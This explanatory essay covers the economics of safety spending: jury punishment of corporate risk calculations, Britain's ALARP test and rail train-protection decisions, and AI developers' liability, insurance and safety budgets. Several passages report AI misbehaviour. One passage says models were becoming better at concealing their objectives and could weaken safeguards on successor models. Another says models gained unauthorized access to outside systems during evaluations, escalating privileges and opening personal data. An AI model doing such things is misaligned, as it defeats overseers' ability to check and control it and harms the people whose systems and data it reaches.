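In real trials, it is hard to separate jurors' anger about a calculation from their anger about the injuries. Viscusi (2000), in *Corporate Risk Analysis*, tried to separate the two in an experiment with almost 500 people eligible for jury service. They read about a carmaker that had decided against a change to a car's electrical system. The change would have prevented ten expected deaths and cost $40 million, or $400 per car. Different groups read different accounts of how the company had decided, and everyone then said whether they would award punitive damages and how much.

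Viscusi (2002), in *Punitive Damages*, added two more versions, which 206 people read. The table shows the results of both studies.

| What the company had done | Share favoring punitive damages | Median award |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| Analysis valuing each death at $800,000, the amount courts had awarded the families | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Analysis valuing each death at $3 million, the regulator's figure | No lower | $10 million |
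| Analysis by a staff engineer that played no part in the decision | 89% | $3 million |
| Analysis, with an explanation that similar studies had led to other safety improvements | 76% | $1 million |

A company that valued life more highly therefore faced a larger penalty. Viscusi attributes this to people taking the company's figure as a starting point and feeling they had to exceed it to get the company's attention. In the last row, a good explanation brought the median award back to what it was with no analysis. The drop from 85% to 76% could easily be chance, because that group had only about 100 people.

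The $3 million analysis may not have been as sound as Viscusi assumed. The change cost $4 million per death prevented, so it failed the test at the regulator's figure. But Viscusi's 2015 article gives $7 million as economists' typical estimate around the time of the study. At that value, preventing the ten deaths was worth $70 million, and the company should have spent the $40 million. The people who punished the company may have been right about the car, but that doesn't explain why they were so much easier on a company that had sold the same car without any analysis.

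In *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, MacCoun accepts Viscusi's results but disputes his explanation, which was hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was after it has happened. MacCoun points out that everyone in the experiment knew about the accident, so hindsight can't explain why the groups differed. The groups had read about different reasons for the company's decision, and they may have thought it worse to foresee deaths and accept them than to give them little thought.

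Jurors who care about what a company knew are making a moral judgment, and the law partly shares it. *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards* (Lempert, 1999) argues that punitive damages exist mainly to punish immoral conduct, such as deliberate or reckless harm, and not to produce the most efficient level of risk. On this view, these jurors are doing their job. But they also give companies a reason not to find out about safety risks.

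Lempert was criticizing an earlier study of hindsight by Viscusi and Reid Hastie, but some of his objections apply to this one too. The participants decided alone, whereas real jurors deliberate together before agreeing on a sum. MacCoun adds that such simulations can show that a bias exists but not how large it is in real trials. Lempert also noted that Exxon had helped fund the hindsight study while it was appealing about $5 billion in punitive damages for the Exxon Valdez oil spill. He vouched for Hastie's integrity but worried that a company can distort a debate by choosing which research to pay for.

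Deliberation may not help defendants. Feigenson's *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?* reviews a book by Viscusi, Hastie and others on some 20 experiments, in which awards became larger and more variable when people decided as a group. A written analysis could therefore plausibly increase what a jury awards, but the tenfold difference in the table is not a forecast of what would happen in court.

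### Whether companies stop writing estimates down

Viscusi thinks carmakers learned from these verdicts to avoid analyzing safety at all, and his main example is GM's faulty ignition switch. GM estimated in 2007 that a recall would cost $100 million, but Viscusi found no sign that anyone had estimated how many lives it would save. The 315-page report that GM commissioned on the failure mentions no safety studies of the switch.

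GM had also told its staff to keep certain words out of documents, including "deathtrap", "Titanic", "safety", "defect" and "dangerous". Employees who test-drove company cars were not supposed to write "This is a lawsuit waiting to happen". GM officials classified the ignition problem as a matter of customer convenience.

GM's list of banned words is good evidence that the company worried about how its documents would sound in court, but much weaker evidence that fear of juries stopped it from making safety calculations. The list didn't ban numbers, and GM had another reason to avoid the word "defect", because carmakers must notify the regulator within five days of identifying a safety defect. Viscusi calls the influence of lawsuits "a reasonable hypothesis" and concedes that nobody knows whether it caused GM's neglect of safety.

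Other companies vary in what they put in writing. DuPont's lawyer taught employees to avoid leaving a paper trail about PFOA, but the concern was what the company knew about the chemical. Twenty-five years after the GM verdict, Meta's staff wrote down both the revenue from scam ads and the fines they expected. Such documents become public only through leaks and lawsuits, so there is no way to tell how many companies make similar calculations or have stopped making them. Nobody seems to have compared what companies wrote before and after a large verdict.

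Viscusi's *The Social Costs of Punitive Damages Against Corporations* compares states that allow punitive damages with states that don't, and finds no significant deterrent effect on accidents, chemical spills or other harms. This counts somewhat against his own argument, because if companies respond that little to the threat of punitive damages, the threat is less likely to have greatly changed how they study safety. But a carmaker sells in every state, so the comparison may miss its response.

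Viscusi would encourage companies to do these analyses by barring victims' lawyers from using them in court, provided the company had followed federal methods and used the government's value of a statistical life. The company could still present the analysis in its defense. It would lose the protection if it had rejected a safer design that the analysis favored.

This plan is weak because the company would choose most of the inputs. Experienced engineers often differed by a factor of 10 or more on the chance of the same ammonia leak, so a company could make a safeguard fail the test without saying anything clearly false. Viscusi's stronger version deals with this better. Companies would file their analyses with the Department of Transportation for approval, so someone who doesn't profit from the answer would check the numbers before anyone is hurt.

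### The British test

Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 requires employers to protect workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable". Risk specialists call this standard ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable". Its meaning comes from a 1949 court case about a coal miner who died when the supports of an underground roadway gave way.

The National Coal Board argued that it could not afford to shore up every roadway in its mines. *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2010), a blog post on safety law, explains that the deciding fact was that only some roadways needed shoring up, so the Board should have assessed which ones. Lord Asquith, one of the judges, said that the owner must make "a computation" that weighs the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avoid it. The owner may refuse to take the precaution only if there is a "gross disproportion" between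 the two.

In *ALARP "at a glance"*, Britain's safety regulator, HSE, presumes that an employer will adopt a safety measure unless the employer can show that its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Spending £1 million to save five workers from bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not. Most cases don't involve a calculation, because HSE expects employers to follow established good practice. Under its guidance on cost-benefit analysis, an employer can't use such an analysis to undermine good practice or as the only argument for refusing a measure.

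No court has decided how large the gap between cost and benefit must be to count as "gross". HSE's nuclear inspectors start from a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, so a measure can cost up to three times its benefit and still be compulsory. For risks to the public, they use a factor of 2 when the risk is low and 10 when it is high.

No calculation can normally justify a risk above a certain level. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* puts that level at about a 1 in 1,000 chance of death a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them. These are guidelines, not legal limits, but above them HSE expects the employer to reduce the risk or stop the activity, except in unusual circumstances.

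Suppose 50 workers at a factory each have a 1 in 5,000 chance a year of being killed by a machine, and new guards costing £400,000 would halve that risk. The guards would prevent 0.005 deaths a year. HSE's current value for a workplace death is £2,264,000, so the benefit is £11,320 a year, or about £194,000 over 20 years at the 1.5% discount rate that HSE recommends for safety benefits.

- **The employer's own costs.** HSE estimates that a death costs the employer £111,200. If the factory counted only that, the guards would be worth less than £10,000, and it would refuse.
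- **An ordinary cost-benefit test.** The guards cost about twice the £194,000 benefit, so the factory would still refuse.
- **ALARP.** With a factor of 3, the factory must pay up to about £583,000, so it has to buy the guards. It could refuse if they cost £700,000.
- **The upper limit.** If each worker's risk were 1 in 500, the factory would have to reduce it or stop using the machine, even if the only solution cost several million pounds.

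Under HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, the employer must also subtract any savings of its own, such as from less damage to equipment, from the cost before making the comparison.

Evans (2013), in *The economics of railway safety*, argues that there is no longer a good reason to make companies spend far more on safety than the calculation suggests. The requirement made sense in 1949, when the only money value for a death was the compensation paid to relatives. A miner's widow received £984, or about £27,000 in 2009 prices. By 2009 the government valued a death at £1.59 million, about 60 times as much. Evans thinks that multiplying this value by 3 or 10 makes companies buy safety measures that are poor value.

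This is a fair objection to the size of the factor, because the money spent on the guards could sometimes save more lives elsewhere. But a company that refuses the guards doesn't have to spend the money on other safety measures. Weighting the comparison toward safety also offsets the employer's interest in a low estimate, which using a higher value of life doesn't do.

### The decision on automatic train protection

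The most public use of the British test was on the railways. After a 1988 crash at Clapham in London killed 35 people, an inquiry recommended that British Rail install automatic train protection, or ATP, on much of its network within five years. ATP monitors a train continuously and brakes it if the driver goes too fast or is about to pass a red signal. British Rail tested it on two lines and found that it worked but cost far more than expected.

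BBC News (1999) put the cost at £14 million per life saved, and Evans's figures give a similar result. Over 20 years, ATP would cost £482 million and prevent £32 million of damage and disruption. That leaves £450 million to prevent deaths and injuries valued at £25 million. A death was then valued at £784,000, so £25 million is equivalent to about 32 deaths, and preventing each would cost about £14 million.

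The £14 million is 18 times the value of a death, which is more than British Rail would have had to spend even under HSE's highest factor. But whether it had to install ATP depended partly on the value used. StrategicRISK suggests that people might have been willing to pay about £2 million per life on the railways, and £14 million is only seven times that. At that value, British Rail would have had to install ATP under the factor for high risks, but not under the factor of 2 for low risks.

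In March 1995 the transport minister, Brian Mawhinney, told Parliament that the costs of fitting automatic train protection (ATP) throughout the network "far outweigh the benefits". According to Hansard (1995), Parliament's official record, the accidents ATP would prevent caused only about 3% of deaths and injuries on the railways, excluding trespassers and suicides. The safety regulator agreed with the decision. Mawhinney also asked for a progress report by July on cheaper ways to prevent the same accidents, and the railways began to develop a system that would brake trains approaching a red signal too fast.

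This became the Train Protection and Warning System, or TPWS. *Evaluating train protection systems* (Riddington, Beck and Cowie, 2004) reports that Railtrack, which had taken over the tracks, expected TPWS to prevent about 65% of the accidents caused by trains passing red signals, at about 20% of the cost of ATP. On August 10, 1999, the government published regulations that required TPWS on all trains and many signals by 2004. Railway Gazette expected this to cost at least £200 million.

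Of the two crashes that made the decision notorious, one happened before those regulations and the other after. At Southall in 1997, a train passed a red signal and seven people died. The train had ATP, but nobody had switched it on. At Ladbroke Grove in October 1999, another train passed a red signal and 31 people died. ATP would have prevented that crash if British Rail had installed it across the network.

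Evans told the BBC after Ladbroke Grove that rejecting ATP had still been correct. The estimated costs would still have exceeded the benefits, at least for the network as a whole. Adding all 31 deaths to the original estimate at £784,000 each would raise the benefits from £57 million to about £81 million, against costs of £482 million.

A better criticism is that British Rail had left disasters out of its calculation. The worst accident in its records that ATP would have prevented had killed seven people. British Rail acknowledged in its report that a crash could easily kill ten times as many, but found no ready way to put a figure on that. Riddington and colleagues simulated accidents of different sizes on the line between Paddington and Didcot, where both crashes happened, and found that ATP would have paid off there more than half the time. Their result suggests that British Rail should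 have considered its busiest lines separately, but it doesn't justify ATP everywhere, because they used a higher value of life and chose the line after the crashes.

The crashes changed policy less than one might expect. The public inquiry recommended installing a more advanced system on the main lines to a fixed timetable. The rail industry replied in 2002 that moving that quickly would cost £75 million per life saved, because TPWS would already have prevented most of the accidents, and the government accepted its argument. HSE also lowered the value it recommended for preventing a death on the railways. It had used £2.65 million to assess TPWS, but stopped encouraging a figure higher than the £1.14 million used for roads (Hansard, 2002). Researchers had found that, even in the aftermath of Ladbroke Grove, people valued preventing a death on the railways about as much as preventing one on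 the roads.

TPWS was running throughout the network by the end of 2003. Evans found that no fatal accident of the kind ATP would prevent had happened between then and early 2012. But TPWS cost £550 million, far more than the early estimate, and its benefits were worth only £99 million. The cost was nearly £11 million per death prevented, not much less than for ATP, although the two calculations use different prices and discounting. Parliament had avoided the question of whether TPWS was reasonably practicable by requiring it.

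The US Congress went further after a collision in California killed 25 people in 2008, requiring railroads to install their version of ATP. The government's analysis put the safety benefits at 5% of the cost, which implies about $165 million per death prevented. In both countries, lawmakers overrode a published calculation in favor of safety, and nobody punished the officials who had made it. The jury in the GM case, by contrast, saw an internal memo that the company had fought to keep secret, and the secrecy may have mattered as much as Ivey's calculation.

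### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof matters most when the estimate is poor, as it usually is. Suppose the £194,000 benefit of the factory's guards could be anything from £65,000 to £580,000. In an ordinary budget meeting, the safety officer would have to show that the guards are worth their £400,000 price. The estimate is too uncertain for that, so the factory would refuse them. Under ALARP, the factory would have to buy the guards unless it could show that the benefit is less than £133,000, a third of the price, and the estimate is too uncertain for that as well.

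The British test also makes the chance of being caught irrelevant. A company in DuPont's position could reject an incinerator if it asked only whether it would have to pay for the much larger harm to its neighbors. Under the British test, it would have to show that the incinerator's cost was grossly disproportionate to that harm, which it could not do if it told the regulator what it knew.

HSE puts the average British worker's risk of a fatal accident at less than 1 in 100,000 a year, so most workplaces are far below the fixed limit and depend on the tilt and on good practice. The limit protects the few people in very dangerous jobs. Without it, a calculation could justify leaving them at high risk because there are so few of them.

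ALARP also depends on someone checking the employer's work. Britain's rail regulator, ORR, recently examined whether companies systematically test what is reasonably practicable. Its review, *Assessing the costs and benefits of health and safety interventions in rail*, found "a lack of consistency" in how they do it. Godfrey and Hines (2025), two of the regulator's directors, report that Network Rail, which now runs the tracks, has since made its staff use a standard cost-benefit tool when they respond to recommendations from accident investigators. Network Rail has not yet decided whether to require the tool for other safety decisions.

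## The financial losses AI developers face from safety failures

British employers must weigh harm to other people even when they would never have to pay for it. No such general rule covers AI developers in the United States, so harm from an unsafe model affects their budgets mainly through lawsuits, fines, and the reactions of customers and investors. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lists many of these costs in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on October 26 before its first public sale of shares.

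### Costs that come back to the developer

Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle copyright claims over pirated books, and its insurance didn't cover all of it (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). The company can afford the settlement. It took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports another $16.8 billion in the third quarter.

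But the settlement paid authors for copying, not people harmed by what a model did. US copyright law lets authors claim a minimum amount for each work without proving what they lost. Someone injured by following a chatbot's bad medical advice has to prove that the advice caused the injury and what the injury cost. Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) mentions a lawsuit against OpenAI by the family of a teenager who died by suicide. Even if courts awarded the full $14.2 million that US transport officials assign to a death, matching the copyright settlement would take more than 100 such awards.

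More claims may follow as companies sell "agents", AI systems that take actions on a user's behalf. *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed possible liability for its agents and an open inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission. Anthropic has also given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover someone else's losses without limit.

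Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models under the European Union's AI Act. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The act's highest fine, for banned practices such as social scoring, is 7% or €35 million. On Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 alone, 3% comes to about $1 billion and 7% to about $2.3 billion. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable models, sets a maximum of $1 million per violation. Anthropic took in that amount about every eight minutes in the third quarter. Both laws fine developers for breaking their rules, so the fines don't depend directly on how much harm a model has done.

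Losing customers could cost more than any of these fines. If Anthropic's revenue fell 5% below its third-quarter rate for a year, it would lose about $3.4 billion. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that the company also depends on a few large customers, including SpaceX and Microsoft. Customers have good reason to leave if a model leaks their data or breaks their software, but much less if it helps a criminal hurt a stranger.

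Anthropic could also lose business because of another developer's mistake. It warns investors that a serious incident at any leading developer could bring public backlash and strict regulation for the whole industry. Each developer therefore bears only part of the damage its failures do to the industry, and has a reason to want its rivals to be careful.

Delaying a release loses sales even if no failure has occurred. If a new model would add 10% to Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, holding it back for a month of extra testing would cost about $560 million in sales. The company's growth slowed that quarter, which Mowshowitz attributes partly to customers preferring competitors' models. A developer that expects such losses has a financial reason to find flaws early, but also a reason not to look for them just before a release.

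The share price should reflect all of these costs, because it depends on the profits that investors expect. On November 10, Anthropic set a price range for its IPO that would raise about $61 billion, according to Law360's *AI Giant Anthropic Launches Plans For Estimated $61B IPO*. A safety scandal that lowered the price by 10% would reduce the amount raised by about $6 billion. A safety team that added a fall in the share price to the expected fines and lost sales would count much of the same loss twice.

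### The warnings in the prospectus

*Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic's section on risk runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's prospectus. Much of the section covers ordinary business problems, such as keeping staff and paying for computing power. But Anthropic also writes that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", especially if people misuse it or let it operate with a high degree of autonomy.

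Some of the warnings concern Anthropic's own work. In *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Nolan (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that its models write much of its code and do a growing share of its research, including safety research. A model with the wrong goals could therefore weaken the safeguards on its successors. The models have also become better at concealing their objectives, so Anthropic may become less able to measure whether they are safe.

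Anthropic warns that any single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry as a whole, may lack the capacity to cover the harm from a catastrophe. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports that the company thinks insurers may also lack the expertise.

Anthropic also says that safety can lose it money. It may delay, restrict or cancel a model that needs more testing, and it tells investors that this could hurt its competitive position and customer relationships. Its refusal to let the US military use its models for every lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, has already had consequences. In February 2026 President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Department of War labeled the company a supply chain risk.

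A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals court upheld the label in September. Nolan reports that Anthropic expects it could suffer "significant reputational harm" however the case ends, and that other customers may delay purchases or demand more protection in their contracts. The company can see these costs in its sales but can't see the surveillance or deaths that its refusal may have prevented, so an ordinary budget would record the refusal as a loss.

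Journalists found these warnings extreme, while Mowshowitz, who writes about AI safety, thinks Anthropic downplayed both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. Both reactions are reasonable, because the warnings are extraordinary for a prospectus but mild given that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%.

### Why a warning isn't a price

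US law requires a company selling shares to tell investors what could go wrong. If its registration statement leaves out something important and the shares fall, investors can sue. A clear warning makes such a lawsuit harder to win. Specific warnings also give companies some protection for their forecasts. Congress excluded initial public offerings from the main legal safe harbor for forecasts, but courts can still dismiss a claim if the company clearly explained the risk.

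Anthropic therefore has a strong reason to include a danger even if its lawyers consider it remote, because an extra paragraph costs almost nothing and an omission could lead to an expensive lawsuit. So the length of the section is a poor guide to how much risk the company thinks it is taking. Warnings can also create legal risk, and Anthropic tells investors that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation."

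To price a catastrophe, investors would need its probability and the size of the loss, and the warnings that journalists quoted from the prospectus include neither. Amodei's 10% to 25% probability is a personal estimate for AI as a whole, not for Anthropic's products.

Even if investors knew the exact probability of extinction, Anthropic's share price would reflect that risk much less well than the risk of a lawsuit that hurts Anthropic alone. Suppose all investors believed there was a 10% chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years. That outcome would make Anthropic's shares worthless, but also government bonds, houses and cash, so selling the shares to buy bonds would give an investor no protection. The State of AI makes the related point that securities law assumes the worst outcome is financial.

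### Harm that stays with other people

Investors need to know only about harm that could reduce the value of their shares. *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) proposes that Anthropic also publish a "Public Risk Statement" on the harm to everyone else. Chakravorti, the dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, has compiled a register of 103 AI risks with the charity Oxfam. It includes the cases of people in the Netherlands whom an algorithm wrongly flagged for fraud and of a content moderator in Kenya who had to label traumatic material.

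These cases show why the harm an AI system causes can stay out of its developer's accounts, though they involve other organizations' systems and so don't show that Anthropic owes anyone money. The victims are often far from the company, may not know which system affected them, and may each have lost too little to justify paying a lawyer. Some losses are also hard to attribute. Chakravorti mentions a doctor in Poland who lost skill by relying too much on an algorithm. A patient who later received a worse diagnosis would struggle to prove that the software was responsible.

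Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with a public purpose and the interests of people affected by the company's conduct. This gives the directors legal room to spend money on preventing harm that would never cost the company anything. But under the law of Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the balance, so outsiders harmed by the company can't.

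Outsiders also bear most of a very large loss, because bankruptcy limits what any company can pay. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion. If one of its models contributed to $1 trillion of damage, that cash would cover at most about 13% of it. The company could try to sell new shares, but few investors would buy them to compensate victims. It has also promised to spend about $800 billion on computing power, so suppliers would compete with victims for the money.

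### Insurers step back

An insurer could charge developers a yearly premium for some of this distant harm. If a developer had to insure against $10 billion of possible damage, and a better safeguard cut its premium by $20 million, the safety team could compare that saving with the price of the safeguard. Ontario and California already charge employers for injuries in a similar way.

Many insurers are instead moving to exclude AI-related losses. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude injuries and damage caused by generative AI from general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion for policies that cover directors' decisions and professional mistakes. Without such clauses, an insurer might have to pay for an AI accident under an old policy that doesn't mention AI.

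Insurers lack the information they need to set a sensible premium. EconoFact explains that they have no reliable data on AI incidents for predicting large losses. According to Insurance Times, Tracey-Lee Kus of the insurance broker Aon told a conference that cyber insurers base prices on past claims and write policies for 12 months. A developer may release several new models during one policy, and claims against an older model may be of little use in predicting claims against the next one.

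OpenAI has bought some insurance for new AI risks, though people familiar with the coverage disagree about the amount. Semafor reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic considered using investors' money to settle claims that insurers wouldn't fully cover. Anthropic's warning about insurance capacity in its IPO prospectus may itself make insurers more careful, since Liberty's head of cyber insurance responds to it in Sellers (2026), *Anthropic's IPO warning on AI catastrophe risk is "a signal"*.

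Insurance exclusions don't necessarily reduce a developer's reason to be careful. Full insurance at a fixed premium would, just as it weakens a firm's reason to pay for cybersecurity. An insurer could restore the incentive by checking the developer's safeguards and reducing the premium if they are good, but insurers haven't built a system to do this for AI.

The history of cyber insurance suggests that insurers may not build a claims history for AI soon. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that the cyber market took about 20 years to mature. Even then, insurers could price risk but couldn't verify security well enough to make customers improve it. CSIS recommends a federal database of AI incidents, modeled on the one pilots use to report aviation hazards. The database would help with frequent,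 moderate accidents, but it can't supply a claims history for a disaster that has never happened.

The lack of insurance matters most to victims of losses larger than the developer's assets. If insurers exclude the risk, nobody has agreed to pay the part the developer can't.

### Estimating AI harm in dollars

Researchers have begun to estimate AI harm without waiting for claims. In 2025 the nonprofit SaferAI published a method for estimating the harm from AI-assisted cyberattacks. It resembles FAIR, the method companies use to assess their own cyber risk. SaferAI's researchers divided attacks into steps and asked experts how a model with a given test score would change the number of attackers, the frequency of attacks, their chance of success and the damage. They then combined the answers in a Monte Carlo simulation.

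A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose 1,000 criminals each attempt two attacks a year, 5% of attacks succeed, and each success does $1 million of damage:

1,000 × 2 × 5% × $1 million = $100 million a year.

If a new model attracts 200 more criminals and raises the success rate to 7%, the total becomes

1,200 × 2 × 7% × $1 million = $168 million a year.

The model adds $68 million of expected harm a year, so a safeguard that blocked half of it would be worth up to $34 million a year to society. The developer's own expected loss might still be close to zero, because victims of a ransomware attack would rarely know which model the attackers had used.

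The objection to such estimates is that complex systems often fail in ways nobody listed. In the 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that when parts of a system interact closely, small failures can combine into accidents that the system's designers didn't foresee. An estimate made by multiplying the probabilities of each step would miss these accidents, because it can only include steps that someone has thought of.

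For example, Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during its cybersecurity evaluations. In one case, Mills reports, a model found a password, used it to become an administrator, collected more passwords, changed settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks. An analyst studying criminals' misuse of the model would probably have missed this incident, because the developer was running the test.

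The steps in a failure also tend to depend on each other. If an analyst gives each of four steps a 10% chance and assumes they are independent, the estimated chance of all four happening is 1 in 10,000. But a model that can complete the first step may almost always complete the others, so the true chance could be close to 1 in 10, a thousand times higher. Adding experts or simulations won't correct this error if they all assume independence.

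Such estimates are still useful for comparing known dangers. A developer could use SaferAI's method to decide whether to work on phishing or ransomware first. Engineers at the European ammonia plant similarly agreed more on the order of risks than on their size. It would be a mistake to use the same figure to conclude that a model's total risk is low enough for release.

### Where rules define catastrophe in dollars

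Lawmakers and developers sometimes use dollar amounts to decide which dangers deserve special treatment. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain model behaviors, such as helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

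OpenAI sets a much higher threshold in its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide which model capabilities need extra safeguards. The April 2025 version defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

| Amount | What it measures |
| --- | --- |
| $1 million | Maximum SB 53 penalty per violation |
| About $1 billion | 3% EU fine on Anthropic's revenue for nine months of 2026 |
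| More than $1 billion | Property damage in SB 53's definition of catastrophe |
| $1.5 billion | Anthropic's copyright settlement |
| $131 billion | Anthropic's cash |
| Hundreds of billions of dollars | Economic damage in OpenAI's definition of severe harm |

Anthropic could pay for a catastrophe at SB 53's threshold with less than a week's revenue. Liability could therefore give it an incentive to prevent one, if the victims could win in court. At OpenAI's threshold, the damage would exceed Anthropic's cash, and liability would give the company no reason to limit damage beyond that amount.

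The definitions also imply different dollar values per death. At $14.2 million per death, SB 53's 50 deaths come to $710 million, fairly close to its $1 billion damage threshold. OpenAI's "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, which equals about 14,000 deaths, more than OpenAI requires to call a harm severe. OpenAI may have had good reasons for this, since economic damage on that scale could also kill people, but its death and damage thresholds are not equivalent in the way a cost-benefit analysis would require.

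These thresholds determine which risks a developer must plan for, but not how much it should spend. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, but it doesn't make them pay for damage that reaches the $1 billion threshold. Because the threshold applies to single incidents, it also excludes large losses spread across many small ones. Five million separate scams that each cost a victim $10,000 would not meet it, despite totaling $50 billion.

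### How customers' losses can pay for safety

A developer may invest in safety even if victims never sue it, because its customers want to avoid accidents. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models this incentive in a market where one AI provider sells access to its model to several competing firms. For example, the firms might be travel agencies whose chatbots save labor but sometimes give travelers bad legal advice, which costs the agencies money through penalties or lost reputation.

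The provider first decides how much safety training to do, then bargains with each agency over the price of access. The agencies decide whether to add their own training before competing for travelers. In Tsoy's main version, the provider pays nothing when an accident happens. It invests in safety because a safer chatbot is worth more to the agencies, and the provider can charge them for part of that added value.

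Tsoy assumes that an agency's cost for each unit it sells is

a + b/Nᵝ,

where N is the total amount of useful safety training. The term a covers the costs that remain with a perfectly trained model, b is the size of the avoidable accident cost, and β determines how quickly training reduces it. Tsoy notes that this is mathematically the same as one of Gordon and Loeb's curves for security spending. The first training examples therefore help the most, and it never pays to eliminate all accidents.

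Suppose β is 1 and each of ten agencies would lose $4 million to accidents when N is 1. An agency can raise N by one for $250,000. It should stop at N = 4, because any further training would cost more than it saved. By then it would have spent $750,000 and reduced its accident losses to $1 million.

Now suppose the provider could raise N to 8 for everyone for $8 million. Each agency's accident costs would fall to $500,000, and it could skip its own $750,000 of training. Each would be $1.25 million better off, or $12.5 million in total, if we ignore the effect on prices. But if the provider can collect only half of this gain through higher fees, it receives $6.25 million, less than the $8 million cost, so it doesn't invest. The agencies would pay more as a group, but each negotiates alone, which Tsoy calls a collective-action problem.

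Competition, by contrast, leads the agencies to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals. When all the agencies improve, these gains largely cancel out, and travelers get lower prices instead. With ten agencies selling moderately similar services (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), a cost reduction is worth four times as much to an agency that makes it alone as it is to each agency when all ten make it. In the example with β = 1, this doubles the safety training that each agency wants.

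Adding competitors doesn't always make AI safer. When there are more agencies, each one also earns less profit and has fewer sales over which to spread the cost of training. Under the same assumptions, an agency in a market of ten would choose about a third less total training than one in a market of two. The provider has more reason to invest as the number of customers grows, because one round of training benefits them all. Tsoy finds that total safety can fall as the first few competitors enter and rise again when there are many.

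Insurance exclusions could strengthen the effect of customers' losses. An agency whose policy no longer covers chatbot errors has to pay for them itself, so it should be willing to pay more for a safer model. Fines on the agencies would have the same effect in Tsoy's economic model. Tsoy also finds that minimum safety standards increase investment, but that very strict ones can make AI unprofitable and drive the provider out of the market.

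Tsoy did not test this theoretical model against real companies' spending. The customers in the model, such as a travel agency using a chatbot, care only about accidents that cost them money. If the chatbot's error costs a traveler $5,000 and the agency $100 in lost business, the main calculation includes only the $100. The model's measure of "market welfare" also leaves out direct harm to consumers, which Tsoy considers separately in an appendix. Tsoy finds that competition can produce more safety than is optimal by this measure, but that doesn't show that the public gets too much safety.

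The main model also has only one provider, which therefore can't lose customers to a rival that skips testing and releases a chatbot a month earlier. In the model, safety training never makes the chatbot less useful or delays its release, although Anthropic lists both delays and restrictions among its business risks.

Tsoy analyzes only lower-impact errors that more training data can reduce, and excludes catastrophic risks. An agency would pay for a chatbot that gives better advice about cancellations, but it has almost no reason to pay extra for a model that is less likely to help someone make a biological weapon, because its purchase would barely change that risk and most of the victims would not be its customers.

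## How AI developers decide what to spend on safety

Lawsuits, fines and unhappy customers give an AI developer some reason to make its models safer. Its leaders still have to decide how much progress to give up for safety, and most of that lost progress doesn't show up as an expense.

### Computing power, staff and time

A safety team needs computing power, skilled staff and time before a release, and the teams that build and sell models want the same things. For example, to find out whether a new training method makes a model less deceptive, researchers have to train and test several versions on chips that another team would use to make the model more capable.

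The price of the chips understates what the developer gives up. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips that cost $3 an hour each, and needs all of them for a month to train its next model. If it lends a tenth of them to the safety team for that month, those chips cost about $22 million, and training takes three days longer. A month's delay could cost a company of Anthropic's size $560 million in sales, so three days could cost $56 million, about two and a half times the price of the chips. The loss would be larger if customers switched to a rival in the meantime.

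Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees from the teams that advance its models to projects such as alignment (getting a model to behave as people intend). If each employee costs $1 million a year, together they cost about 0.15% of the company's annualized third-quarter revenue. Anthropic can easily afford the salaries, but it can't quickly hire another 100 people who know how to train its models.

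Safety work can also help a developer recruit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive writes that many employees joined because of some responsible practice the company was known for. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down why, and says those companies then take more interest in the practice. An estimate of accident losses would leave out this recruiting benefit.

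Developers seldom publish how they divide their computing power between safety and other work. The division also depends on what counts as safety work, because training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell.

### Thresholds and judgment

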